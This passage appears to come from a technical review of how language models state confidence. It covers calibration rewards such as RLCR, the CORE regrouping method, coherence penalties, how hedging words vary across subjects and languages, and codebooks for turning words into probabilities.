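They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out to

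*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The best confidence is therefore *q* = *p*, which gives *p*². Since *p*² is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, reporting confidence honestly doesn't conflict with accuracy.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier penalty, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0, so the model would earn more reward by giving the wrong answer.

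A model that reached the optimum of this reward would give every answer its true chance of being correct, so its probabilities for rival answers would total no more than one. But the reward applies to one answer at a time. If a model gives 0.7 to one birth year on its first try and 0.7 to another on its second, the reward doesn't compare the two. The model loses reward only because confidences like these turn out to be too high on average, so whether the total stays at or below one depends on how well calibrated the model is.

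The results fit this reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after training with the usual reward, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1 and 63.0 percent). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after the usual training and 0.40 without training.

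Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in different answers added up to one. They generated several answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The totals clustered closely around one on the kind of question used in training, but exceeded one on other kinds, though by less than after the usual training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

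Part of the improvement in calibration came from having the model write out its doubts before stating a confidence. Leaving out this step raised the gap on the training task from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to a model trained with the usual reward barely helped, leaving a gap of 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

### Rewarding several answers at once

A reward can compare rival answers only if the model gives them together. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, had Qwen3-8B give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. For *K* answers, the reward is

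Σ *c*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

When only one answer can be correct, a separate reward for following the required format drops to zero if the confidences total more than one. The rule rightly allows totals below one for three guesses, because all of them may be wrong. The total should equal the probability that one of the three is correct.

Puri and colleagues found that the model had a strong tendency to make its confidences sum to one even when the total should have been lower, and training didn't remove this tendency. On the questions with missing text, fewer than 30 percent of its sets of three answers contained the correct one. For its first answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and one confidence.

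The same tendency appears in a medical example where no rule about the total applied. For a patient who was coughing up blood, the model gave probabilities of 0.45 for pulmonary embolism, 0.35 for pneumonia and 0.20 for tuberculosis. These total exactly one, but the dataset lists nine acceptable diagnoses for this patient, including both pneumonia and tuberculosis. Each number was meant to be the probability that the diagnosis was on that list, so the numbers did not need to add up to one.

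The model was nevertheless well calibrated overall on the medical questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy for whole sets of answers was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model that got no reward for calibration. However, its first diagnosis was correct 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a model trained on single answers.

A driver who asks for three possible causes could be misled in the same way. If the model makes the three confidences sum to one by default, its words will look coherent but leave no room for a fourth cause. Adding a "none of these" option, as in Wang, Ma and Liu's prompts, would let the total be one while still showing that the cause may not be listed. Puri and colleagues didn't test this.

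### Training on regrouped questions

A model's answers can change when someone merges or splits the options, and neither of these rewards addresses this problem. Noh and colleagues propose a method that does, CORE (coherence under regrouping). It trains the model on several versions of each question, with the options reordered, merged or split, or with one option dropped or added. The model learns to give probabilities that match a single distribution over the original options, whatever the form of the question.

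That distribution mixes the correct answer with the untrained model's own probabilities. For a group of options *B*, the target is

*q*(*B*) = *w* · *h*(*B*)/Σ*h* + (1 − *w*) · *P*₀(*B*)/Σ*P*₀

*P*₀ is the set of probabilities the untrained model gave for the original options. *h* puts 95 percent of its weight on the correct option and spreads the other 5 percent evenly over all the options, including the correct one. Both sums run over the groups in the version being asked, and they equal one unless that version drops or adds an option. The weight *w* is 0.3, so the target stays fairly close to the model's original probabilities.

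In a three-option version of the car example, the battery is at fault. If the untrained model gave 0.5 to the battery, 0.3 to the starter motor and 0.2 to the ignition switch, the targets are 0.640, 0.215 and 0.145. The target for "battery or starter motor" must then be 0.855, the sum of the first two. A model that matches the target on every version is coherent across all of them.

During training, the model draws 16 answers to each version from its own probabilities *p*. Each answer *a* earns

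log *q*(*a*) − log *p*(*a*)

If the model gives "battery or starter motor" 0.60 instead of 0.855, that answer gets a reward of 0.35, and training makes it more probable. The ignition switch, at 0.40 instead of 0.145, gets a reward of −1.01 and becomes less probable. The average reward is never above zero and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the target. Without the reward's second term, the model would maximize its reward by putting all its probability on the option with the highest target. In trial runs without it, merged options that didn't contain the correct answer got 3.7 to 5.2 times as much probability as the sum of their parts.

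The table gives results for the smallest model. "Mismatch" is how much probability, in points, would have to move between groups to make the answer to a merged or split question agree with the original answer. "Calibration gap" is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, also in points.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mismatch | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
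| Correct answers, original questions | 66.6 | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| Correct answers, regrouped questions | 69.3 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| Correct answers and closeness to the untrained model, regrouped questions | 69.0 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| CORE | 67.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training on correct answers made the mismatch worse. It made the model more confident on each question separately, so a merged option the model didn't choose got almost no probability, even if it contained an option the model had just favored.

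CORE cut the mismatch to 5.8 points and improved accuracy over the untrained model. Training on correct answers to the regrouped questions gave about 2 points more accuracy than CORE, but a larger mismatch. Changing *w*, the weight on the correct answer, involves a similar trade-off. With no weight on the correct answer, the mismatch fell slightly further, to 5.5, but accuracy was only 64.3. With all the weight on it, the mismatch was 11.8 and the calibration gap was 13.3.

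Reinforcement learning was unnecessary. Training the model directly towards the same targets, without sampling any answers, gave practically the same mismatch (5.7 or 5.8, depending on the method). The benefit comes from the shared target, so a developer could get most of it with simpler training.

At all five model sizes, CORE reduced the mismatch from between 10.2 and 16.4 points to between 4.1 and 5.8, and raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Training used only the wording "X or Y", but in the smallest model the mismatch also stayed below 7.1 points with "either", "one of" and "any of", though it was 11.7 with "X / Y". Training on a different collection of images and questions reduced the mismatch to 8.3 points but improved accuracy by little more than one point.

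CORE may work somewhat less well in other settings. Noh and colleagues chose its settings on the same questions they used to evaluate it, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should. All the main tests used image questions with three to six fixed options. The merged options always named their members, as "battery or starter motor" does, and Noh and colleagues leave broader descriptions such as "an electrical fault" to future work. An assistant that writes its own list of causes has no fixed options to regroup, so someone would first have to extract the causes from its answer.

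### Consistency as a training signal

CORE uses correct answers as part of its target, but checking coherence doesn't require them. Coherence is therefore an attractive training signal for forecasts whose outcomes nobody will know for years.

This idea grew out of tests on forecasts. Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' forecasts obey selected rules of probability. According to Andrews's summary, even models that reasoned at length broke the rules substantially, and more consistent models forecast more accurately. Chandak and colleagues (2025) later found that reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations on the same checks, although the training didn't aim at consistency. But better calibration doesn't always bring better coherence. When Noh and colleagues made the smallest d3 model's probabilities less extreme, its calibration gap fell from 5.6 to 1.9 points,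 but the mismatch between groupings hardly changed.

Andrews proposes training models directly on coherence. A program first divides a situation into exclusive outcomes, then builds events from them, such as rain in Boston but not in New York. The model gives a probability for each event, and the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. The method needs no human labels because the relations between events follow from how the program built them. The penalty detects any incoherence that another test could find in the same answers.

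Andrews also suggests that the program describe the same event in several ways, so that the penalty covers answers that change with the wording, and that it keep the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, because two different characters need not agree. According to Andrews, Pres and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many desirable properties of language models amount to consistency between answers to related questions, and that developers should train for such consistency directly. Andrews identifies which consistency conditions are needed for probabilities. Neither proposal shows how well the training would work, since Andrews reports no experiments and describes Pres and colleagues' work as a general program.

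Dragonevskiy argues that a model needs a separate signal to make its probabilities add up because of how models learn from text. Suppose half of all writers believe that a certain car usually fails because of its battery, and the other half deny it. Of the believers, 60 percent write in the style of an online forum and 40 percent in the style of a manual. Among the deniers, these percentages are reversed. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the battery claim a probability of 0.6 when the question reads like a forum post and 0.4 when it reads like a manual.

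Within each style, the probabilities for the claim and its denial add up to one. But a driver who asks about the claim in forum style and about its denial in manual style gets 0.6 both times, which adds up to 1.2. More data won't change this, because the model already predicts the text correctly. Its answers depend on style because a text's style is evidence about its author, even though the style of a user's question isn't evidence about the car. Only a training signal that compares answers across styles can teach the model to ignore style here.

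### Coherent but uninformative

One objection to training for coherence is that coherent probabilities can still be useless, as when a model gives every outcome on a list the same probability. Unfounded certainty can also be coherent, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training for coherence can produce useless answers. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of true and false statements, with a penalty when its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't sum to one or when its answers differed between two question formats. The median violation on new pairs of a statement and its negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the statements. But two of the four training runs collapsed, and the resulting models did no better than chance on questions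 that required chaining two comparisons together. Collapsed models either gave everything a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

Answering 0.5 to everything avoids the penalty only because the penalty covered pairs of outcomes. Three exhaustive outcomes at 0.5 each total 1.5, so a penalty on larger sets would have applied. But with sets of three, the model could still avoid the penalty by answering one third to everything, or by assigning all the probability to a wrong outcome.

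The remedy was to add a Brier penalty on statements whose truth is known. In ten new runs with both penalties, the median violation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in runs with neither. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 84.8 percent compared with 83.2 percent. One run still got clearly worse, and another just missed the standard Dragonevskiy set in advance.

A further test separated the two penalties. With the Brier penalty alone, the median violation on statement pairs was 0.118, so training on the right answers by itself made the probabilities more coherent. But disagreement between question formats fell only when the consistency penalty was included. Each penalty corrected something the other missed. The right balance between them depends on the model. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model reached only 51 percent accuracy on true and false statements,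 close to guessing.

RLCR discourages uninformative confidences because its reward depends on whether the answers are correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. If it states 0.5 every time, it is calibrated but loses 0.25 per answer to the Brier penalty. If it can separate its answers into a half that are each 90 percent likely to be correct and a half that are each 10 percent likely, and states 0.9 and 0.1 accordingly, it loses an average of only 0.09. Multi-answer training uses the same kind of penalty, and its reward also increases with the number of correct answers.

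CORE keeps the model informative by holding its probabilities close to those it gave before training. Noh and colleagues found that the smaller mismatch didn't come from lower confidence. The average probability of the model's top choice was 63.8 percent after training and 63.7 before. When they replaced the images with blank ones, the trained model's accuracy fell by almost 30 points, so it was still using the images.

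Moving a finished set of probabilities to the closest coherent one carries little risk of this kind, because it changes the answers as little as possible. It can't add information either. Hess and Levine face the problem in a different application, where a small classifier reads probabilities from a model's internal activity. Without labels, such a classifier could satisfy a coherence test by always answering 0.5. One method they build on therefore adds a second penalty, so that for a statement with probability *a* and a negation with probability *b* the total penalty is

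(*a* + *b* − 1)² + min(*a*, *b*)²

The penalty is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1. This prevents uninformative answers, but it also penalizes justified doubt. Complete certainty carries no penalty, even about a coin toss, so a model trained with this penalty would learn to avoid "roughly even chance" when that is correct.

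## How models choose hedging words, and training that choice

A model whose probabilities add up to one can still describe them in words that contradict each other. Testers can convert the words back into numbers with a codebook, but this only works if the model uses each word for roughly the same probability every time.

### The same word in different subjects

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o, answer seven sets of questions on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. Each answer had to contain one hedging phrase. The researchers then scored each phrase by the share of answers containing it that were correct.

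On new questions from the same collection, these values missed the actual accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 17.7 points on the other collections. When the models stated a number instead of using a phrase, the average error was 16.6 points. A codebook fitted to the same subject was more accurate than the model's own numbers for six of the seven models, while one from another subject was less accurate than those numbers, also for six of the seven. The order of the phrases also changed between collections, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere.

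A model could say "likely" whenever it is about 70 percent confident and still be wrong more often in law than in general knowledge, so these results don't prove that the models changed how they use the words. Liu and Cohan therefore measured confidence instead of accuracy in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They had 13 models answer questions from 11 collections, sampled 20 more answers to each question, and counted how many agreed with the original. They defined each word's value as the average agreement for the sentences that contain it.

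| Model | Average error, same collection | Average error, other collections | Agreement on the order of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The average confidence behind a GPT-5 hedging word must shift by roughly 0.15 or more from one collection to another, because ordinary scatter within a collection accounts for an error of only 0.11.

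The high agreement on order is partly misleading, because Liu and Cohan count the absence of a hedge as one of the "words". Models are usually more confident in sentences without a hedge, which makes any two rankings look similar. Excluding these sentences lowered the agreement from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are also less impressive than they look, because the values of its words differ so little (their standard deviation is about 8 percent of their mean) that they are easy to predict in a new subject. With such small differences, a reader also learns very little from which word the model chose.

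Wagner and Abend's objection to treating repeated answers as a measure of belief applies to this study too. Both studies also look only at hedges on the answer the model chose, which is a more specific problem for whole lists. In a yes-or-no question, a sensible best guess has at least an even chance of being right. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure that only 4 of 49 combinations of model and collection had a phrase with an accuracy below 10 percent, but a model that always gives its best guess has little use for such a phrase. A list of three or more outcomes needs words for low probabilities, since at most one outcome can be above one half. We know much less about how consistently models use those words.

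### Why a fixed codebook misjudges the total

Suppose a tester builds a codebook from a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, where the model uses "likely" for 0.7 and "unlikely" for 0.3. When the model discusses cars, it uses "likely" for 0.5 and "unlikely" for 0.25. Asked which of three parts caused a fault, it calls the battery likely and the other two unlikely. The model's probabilities add up to 1, but the codebook's values add up to 1.3.

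The error can also hide a real problem. If the model uses "likely" for 0.85 and "unlikely" for 0.4 in a third subject, and describes two rival outcomes with those words, its probabilities total 1.25 even though the codebook's values for those words total 1.

If the codebook's values are too high by *d* for every word, the total for *n* outcomes is too high by *nd*. With GPT-5's drift of 0.15, the total for three outcomes could be too high by 0.45. This is close to a worst case, because it requires all the words to drift in the same direction. Both studies give some reason to expect that, since they found that the values of a model's words tend to rise with its accuracy on a collection. But in a list, more confidence in one outcome should mean less in the others, so some of the drift may cancel.

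Ranges are less sensitive to small drifts than single numbers are. A tester can also reduce the problem by building the codebook from the same kind of questions as those in the test, and by including the words the model uses for outcomes it rejects as well as for its best guess.

### Describing a known probability

The meaning of a hedging word can drift because the model misjudges its own confidence or because it chooses words inconsistently. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) removed the first cause by supplying the probability. They gave nine models lists of 100 numbers scattered around a known value between 0.05 and 0.95, and the models summarized each list with one of seven terms the IPCC uses. They presented the numbers as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or northern lights sightings, and had the models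 answer each question ten times.

GPT-5.4 gave the same word in all ten repetitions, whatever the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are). It used one word for each probability and moved to stronger words as the probability rose, and the subject hardly affected its choices. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for keeping the words in order, and the next best models were Qwen3-32B at 0.78 and Qwen3-4B at 0.70. Its words were also close to published human scales, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models in that comparison.

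Most of the weaker models gave fairly consistent answers but chose poor words. Telling them the probability, instead of having them work it out from 100 numbers, didn't improve their scores, so their difficulty was in choosing the words.

GPT-5.4's steadiness seems to conflict with GPT-5's drift, but the models differ and so do their tasks. GPT-5 had to judge its own confidence and could use any phrase. To find out which of these two differences matters, someone could have GPT-5.4 answer ordinary questions and hedge with only the seven terms, but nobody appears to have done this. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also described each event on its own, so they never asked for words for both a flood and no flood.

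The models also had to say how certain the prediction was, meaning how tightly the 100 numbers clustered. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this, or 0.57 under a different measure of spread. This matters because ordinary hedges can express either how likely something is or how certain that estimate is. "It's possibly the battery" could mean that the battery has a moderate chance of being at fault, or that the assistant has little evidence. Only the first meaning gives a probability that can be added to those of the other possible causes.

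### Different languages

Terranova and colleagues studied how native speakers of seven languages interpret a model's hedges. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence in each language, and the speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that each answer suggested. Across all levels, the average range was 39 to 61 percent in English, 47 to 69 percent in Italian and 34 to 60 percent in Japanese.

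The midpoints for Italian and Japanese are about 11 points apart. If every word in a list of three differed by that much, the totals would differ by about 33 points. But the gap varies by phrase. Italian and Hindi speakers gave especially high values to the least confident phrases, which would inflate the totals of long lists, where most outcomes are improbable. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident phrases.

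Each language had only seven to ten readers, and the phrases weren't translations of one another. The model may have chosen stronger phrases in Italian, or Italians may read similar phrases as stronger. Either way, a codebook based on English would give the wrong totals.

### Teaching a model which word to use

Researchers have tried to correct models' hedges since at least 2022. Early work, known as linguistic calibration, aimed to match the hedging words to how often the model is right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mielke and colleagues trained a separate predictor to estimate whether an answer was correct, then steered the model towards a suitable hedge. In 2024, Band and colleagues extended the idea to long texts with many claims.

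Eikema and colleagues instead match hedging words to how consistently the model gives the same answer. In their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a model answers each question ten times. The confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it. A fixed table turns this share into a hedging word, and a second model works the word into the answer. The original model then trains on these hedged answers, without anyone having to supply correct ones.

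The table covers the whole scale with nine terms:

| Term | Confidence |
|---|---|
| impossible | 0–10% |
| almost impossible | above 10 to 20% |
| unlikely | above 20 to 30% |
| somewhat doubtful | above 30 to 40% |
| possible | above 40 to 55% |
| likely | above 55 to 70% |
| quite likely | above 70 to 80% |
| very likely | above 80 to 90% |
| certain | above 90 to 100% |

Eikema and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using a score that is 1 when a model's hedging words match its confidence exactly and 0.5 when they are unrelated to it. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.59. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. In the largest model, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the hedging worked almost as well on two collections of questions that weren't used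 in training.

FUT has no rule about competing answers, but its training data are still coherent. Suppose five of the ten answers blame the battery, three the starter motor and two the ignition switch. FUT compares each answer with the other nine, which gives shares of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9, so the words are "possible", "unlikely" and "almost impossible". These shares total only 7/9 because FUT doesn't count an answer as matching itself. But the full shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent fall in the same three ranges. An answer that appears *n* times out of ten always gets a word whose range includes *n*/10. Since the full shares always total one, the words pass the range test.

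This requires every answer to contradict all its rivals. If some answers say only "an electrical fault", they may not contradict "the battery" or "the starter motor", and would then add to the confidence in both.

The trained model has no such guarantee, because it chooses a word for one answer at a time without comparing it with the alternatives. In one published example, the model gave five answers when asked who directed *Two of Us*. It named four people, two with "unlikely", one with "somewhat doubtful" and one with "almost impossible". The low ends of these words' ranges total 80 percent, so the words are compatible and allow for the director being someone else.

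In another example, about the film *Anything Else*, the model called Woody Allen "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely" to be the director in different answers, and called a rival answer "almost impossible". "Certain" requires more than 90 percent and "almost impossible" more than 10, so those two are narrowly incompatible. "Very likely" would be compatible with "almost impossible". Eikema and colleagues score each answer against the model's confidence in it, so their results don't show how often such conflicts occur.

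A more obvious problem is the word "impossible", which the largest model attached to about a third of its answers in the main test. An ordinary reader would take "It is impossible that Smith directed the film" to mean that Smith didn't direct it, but here it means that Smith is the model's answer and has a chance of up to 10 percent. Ten rival answers could all be "impossible" by the table's definitions, while in ordinary English that would mean nobody directed the film. The problem is easy to avoid, since the model scored slightly better (0.80 instead of 0.78) when Eikema and colleagues tried a different set of terms with "highly improbable" at the bottom.

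### Rewriting the answer afterwards

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite a model's answers without changing the model itself. They first build a dictionary of hedging phrases. A model inserts each phrase into statements that nobody can verify, and three small models rate how confident the results sound. They then fit each phrase's ratings with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with an average and a spread. Two phrases with the same average can therefore have different entries if the ratings for one vary more.

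To hedge an answer, the method needs an estimate of the model's confidence. The most successful version samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning and uses the relative size of the largest group. A correction learned from questions with known answers then adjusts this estimate. If *m* is the original confidence and *m*′ the corrected one,

log(*m*′/(1 − *m*′)) = *w* · log(*m*/(1 − *m*)) + *b*

where *w* and *b* are the two numbers learned. The method looks up the five phrases whose curves are closest to the corrected confidence, and a model rewrites the answer with their help.

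Across five open models and three collections of questions, this version reduced the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy by 45 to 59 percent on average. When the correction came from a different collection, the reduction was 30 to 62 percent. In these results, the three small models rated the expressed confidence. Yeh and colleagues checked those ratings against human ones but didn't test the rewritten answers on people.

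The method hedges only one answer, taken from the largest group, so competing answers get no words. If a developer used it on a whole list, the correction could make coherent probabilities incoherent. For example, with *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, which total 1.23. The developer would have to make the corrected numbers total 1 again before looking up phrases.

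Neither method requires the hedging words for competing outcomes to be consistent with one another. Both match the wording of each claim to the confidence in that claim alone. FUT's training data are coherent only because the shares come from a single set of samples.

### What would guarantee coherent words

A model doesn't need special training on sets of words to describe an exhaustive set coherently. Two conditions are enough:

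- The probabilities for all the outcomes come from one coherent distribution.
- A fixed codebook turns each probability into a word whose range includes it.

A model can always meet the second condition if the codebook's ranges cover the whole scale. When both conditions hold, the model's probabilities lie within the ranges and sum to 1, so the words pass the range test regardless of how many outcomes there are or how wide the ranges are.

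The average values of the words can still add up to more or less than 100 percent. The table shows how four codebooks describe probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. ICD 203 has two rows because 20 percent is on the boundary between two terms.

| Codebook | Words for 50, 30 and 20 percent | Lowest and highest total | Total of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUT | possible, unlikely, almost impossible | 70–105 | 87.5 |
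| ICD 203 | roughly even chance, unlikely, very unlikely | 70–120 | 95 |
| ICD 203 | roughly even chance, unlikely, unlikely | 85–145 | 115 |
| IPCC | about as likely as not, unlikely, unlikely | 33–132 | 82.5 |
| UK yardstick | realistic possibility, unlikely, highly unlikely | 75–105 | 90 |

All five descriptions pass the range test, but none has midpoints that add up to 100. A tester who used midpoints would find the same probabilities too low under one reading of ICD 203 and too high under the other. Each midpoint can differ from the true probability by up to half the width of its range, so the total can be off by up to half the combined width. For FUT's three words that is 17.5 points, enough to explain why their midpoints add up to 12.5 less than 100.

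The British row shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The set passes even though no term on the yardstick includes 50 percent and "realistic possibility" is only the nearest choice.

Words that pass the check can still obscure differences in probability between outcomes. In this example, the IPCC's scale uses the same word for 30 and 20 percent. Words with narrower ranges preserve more of these differences, but readers may not recognize them.

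The guarantee also holds only for readers who use the same codebook. Liu and Cohan reproduce a survey of human readings in which the median is 50 percent for "about even" and 20 percent for "unlikely". A reader who used these values, and took "about as likely as not" to mean the same as "about even", would add the IPCC's three terms up to 90 percent.

The easiest way for a developer to meet both conditions is to have the model produce all the probabilities together and have ordinary software look up the word for each. The software would use the same word for the same probability, regardless of the subject or whether the model treats the claim as true. GPT-5.4 might do nearly as well without the software, given its results with known probabilities, but the smaller models in that study clearly wouldn't. The conditions are much harder to meet across separate conversations, because the probabilities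 may come from different distributions.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks for high standards of honesty, according to the company's *Claude’s new constitution*. A summary by hugobowne, in *Claude’s Constitution*, lists being calibrated as part of that honesty.

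A model can try to meet such requests one claim at a time. The requests are still relevant to whether hedging words add up across outcomes, because Kato's proof for probabilities implies that a model whose words were calibrated for every outcome, including the ones it rejects, would be coherent on average. But a model could also meet them by hedging only its best guess, and a reader would then have no hedges for the other outcomes to add to it.

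Asking for hedges doesn't ensure that users see them. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5 percent of its responses.

### Adding numbers to the words

An assistant could avoid much of this trouble by putting a number after each hedging word, as in "likely (about 60 percent)". Readers could then add up the numbers without having to guess what the words mean. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, far more readers gave estimates within the official range when that range appeared next to the word.

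Stating a percentage also leaves less room for a bias that no codebook for single words can remove. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people read "possible" as more probable when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common. Readers may therefore overestimate the probability of the most frightening diagnoses in a list.

The main objection to using numbers instead of hedging words is that the numbers may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that models' stated numbers were less accurate than their hedging phrases when the phrases were interpreted with a codebook from the same subject. But users don't have that codebook, so the comparison makes the phrases look more accurate than they would be in use. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of their largest model to output a number instead of a hedge. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.78 for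 words, so neither form seems much harder to learn.

Numbers can also seem more precise than the evidence supports. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually take round numbers as approximate, so "about 60 percent" is less misleading than "61 percent". People with little mathematical training may misread either figure. Speakers tend to prefer words, but listeners, such as an assistant's users, tend to prefer numbers.

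A word alone is often good enough for a single uncertain claim, but the case for including numbers is much stronger for a list of competing outcomes. Under FUT's table, "possible, unlikely, almost impossible" and "50, 30 and 20 percent" describe the same three causes, but a driver can tell only from the numbers that the battery is as likely to be at fault as the other two parts combined. The words still help readers skim the list, and a mismatch such as "unlikely (70 percent)" would reveal a mistake that readers couldn't spot from the word or the number alone.
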